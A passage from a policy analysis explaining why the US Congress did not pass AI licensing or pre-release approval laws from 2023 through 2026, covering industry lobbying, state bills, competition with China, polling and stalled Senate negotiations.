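Lobbying spending is harder to interpret. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Companies must disclose which subjects they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each or what they ask for, so the figures don't show whether OpenAI spent the money supporting a license, opposing one or lobbying on something unrelated, such as energy policy.

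State laws provide better evidence that industry opposition matters. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and international rules, describes significant industry pushback against California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. In New York, an early version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required outside evaluations of models. Lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition, and the governor signed the act in December 2025. California lawmakers added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passing the bill. According to CSIS, the states' strictest proposals generally failed, and those that became law were closer to what companies already did.

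The pattern is persuasive, but it does not prove that lobbying decided each case. Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, and Illinois approved a bill that kept mandatory outside evaluations despite opposition.

Congress never reached the equivalent stage with a licensing proposal in 2023 or 2024, so companies had no clause to weaken. Industry opposition would probably have been a serious obstacle to a bill, but it less directly explains why Blumenthal and Hawley never introduced one.

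### Competition with China

By 2025 the debate had changed a great deal. Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May. Goldman (2025) noted in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* that the hearing was about winning an AI race with China, and that Altman hardly mentioned safety, which he had brought up dozens of times in 2023. When Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, asked how close China was, Altman said the United States was ahead by "not a huge amount of time", and that keeping the lead would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

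At the same hearing, he rejected prior government approval of models, the central power in his 2023 proposal. Models had by then improved well beyond GPT-4, so he was turning against approval as the future systems he had wanted to license came closer. He could still have argued that those systems had not arrived yet.

Two events in January 2025 strengthened the case against a license. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, which no American license could have prevented. Opponents of licensing could then argue that strict rules in the United States would leave the world using Chinese open models.

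The Trump administration adopted much of this view in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan supported open-source and open-weight models and let developers decide whether to publish weights. It also called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and recommended limiting a state's AI funding if its AI rules might make the funding less effective.

A dispute over state laws then made any federal safety bill harder to negotiate. As CSIS recounts, Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025. That December Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override many state laws. Supporters of laws like SB 53 risked losing them in exchange for something weaker, while many opponents of state regulation had little reason to accept a federal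 law that left it in place.

Competition with China cannot explain why none of the schemes was enacted before 2025, though it explains the politics of that year well. Altman changed his position 20 months after Blumenthal and Hawley released their framework, and DeepSeek released R1 after the Congress that received the framework had ended.

Rivalry with China could justify either keeping weights secret or publishing more of them, depending on whether a senator worried more about China copying American models or about everyone else adopting Chinese ones. In April 2023, for example, Matheny wanted a license largely because he thought American companies should not share powerful models with the country's competitors.

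### Public support for approval

Public opposition does not explain the failure either. In one American poll listed by AI Impacts, a research group, 55 percent favored and 41 percent opposed a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the FDA regulates drugs and medical devices. In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 65 percent of voters supported requiring developers to show that advanced models were safe before releasing them, and 11 percent were opposed. Voice of the People's *Current Polling on the Government’s Role in Regulating AI* reports that majorities in both parties support licensing AI developers.

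Voters were also doubtful about open weights. YouGov polled them for the AI Policy Institute in September 2023, while the senators were presenting their framework. *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47 percent opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23 percent supported it. In another of the institute's polls, *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*, 67 percent wanted developers to test every model before release to make sure it could not help create biological weapons.

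The support is less solid than it looks. Support differed by 10 points (55 and 65 percent) and opposition by 30 (41 and 11 percent), which suggests that the wording made a difference. It is easier to agree that a model should be safe than to want another federal agency. Some figures also come from other countries. For example, ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* found that 70 percent of British voters thought the government should have the power to prohibit the release of AI models.

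These poll questions did not measure how much people cared. A majority of voters can favor a policy without voting against a senator who ignores it. In 2026 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Politico that AI was consistently among the top issues for voters in his district, and often the most important one. That was stronger pressure than any of the earlier polls show, yet Congress did not pass a frontier AI law before that year's election.

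### The same obstacles in 2026

Events in 2026 can help show which obstacles lasted. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, talked of an order under which companies would release such models "after they've been proven safe". Such an order would have been close to a deployment license.

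The order Trump issued in June was much weaker. It set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as stopping short of licensing. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that in August the White House gave some companies an outline of how the framework would work but did not publish the details.

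The administration was willing to use compulsion elsewhere. On 12 June it issued an export control directive, without needing a licensing law, that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The directive depended on hosted access, because nobody could have checked the citizenship of people running the models if the weights had been public.

Senate objections to letting the government block models had weakened. Thune, by then the majority leader, was negotiating with Cruz and Klobuchar over a bill that would let officials stop the release of certain unsafe models. Three years earlier, his office had objected to licensing because of bottlenecks, and his own bill had expressly denied the Commerce Department the power to block models. Stan reported that the new draft would let a company challenge such a decision in federal court. The main dispute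 was over who should run the safety tests.

OpenAI had also changed its position again. LaCasse reports that on 9 September the company urged congressional offices to pass safety legislation, and that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that it was lobbying for mandatory national requirements. He also supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with Altman's testimony the year before. OpenAI's support was not enough to get a law passed in 2023 and has not been so far in 2026.

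A lack of legislative text was no longer the problem. In September Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on the evaluation bill they had introduced a year earlier, citing recent cases of AI agents breaking into computer systems. Solender (2026) noted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act before the November election and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

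The Democrats were not united either. Gold (2026) reports in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns about the bill Klobuchar was negotiating. In October Cantwell set out six principles of her own in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). In the House, Foster and Ted Lieu wanted a special committee on AI, but LaCasse reports that Democrats on the committees that already oversaw the subject might be hard to win over.

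By 29 September the Senate talks had stopped. Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord is voluntary, so companies do not need the government's permission to release a model, whether they host it or publish its weights.

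The obstacles that lasted were mostly political. Congress still could not agree on who should test models or what should happen to state laws, and the president still preferred voluntary arrangements. Two obstacles that were important in 2023, the lack of bill text and Thune's resistance to blocking powers, had largely disappeared. Competition with China remained an argument against slowing down, but it had not stopped the administration from restricting who could use an American model.

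In both 2023 and 2026, the White House moved faster than Congress, and its measures were easier to undo than a law. Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months. The accord could last longer if the companies find it useful, but a later president could drop it as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order.
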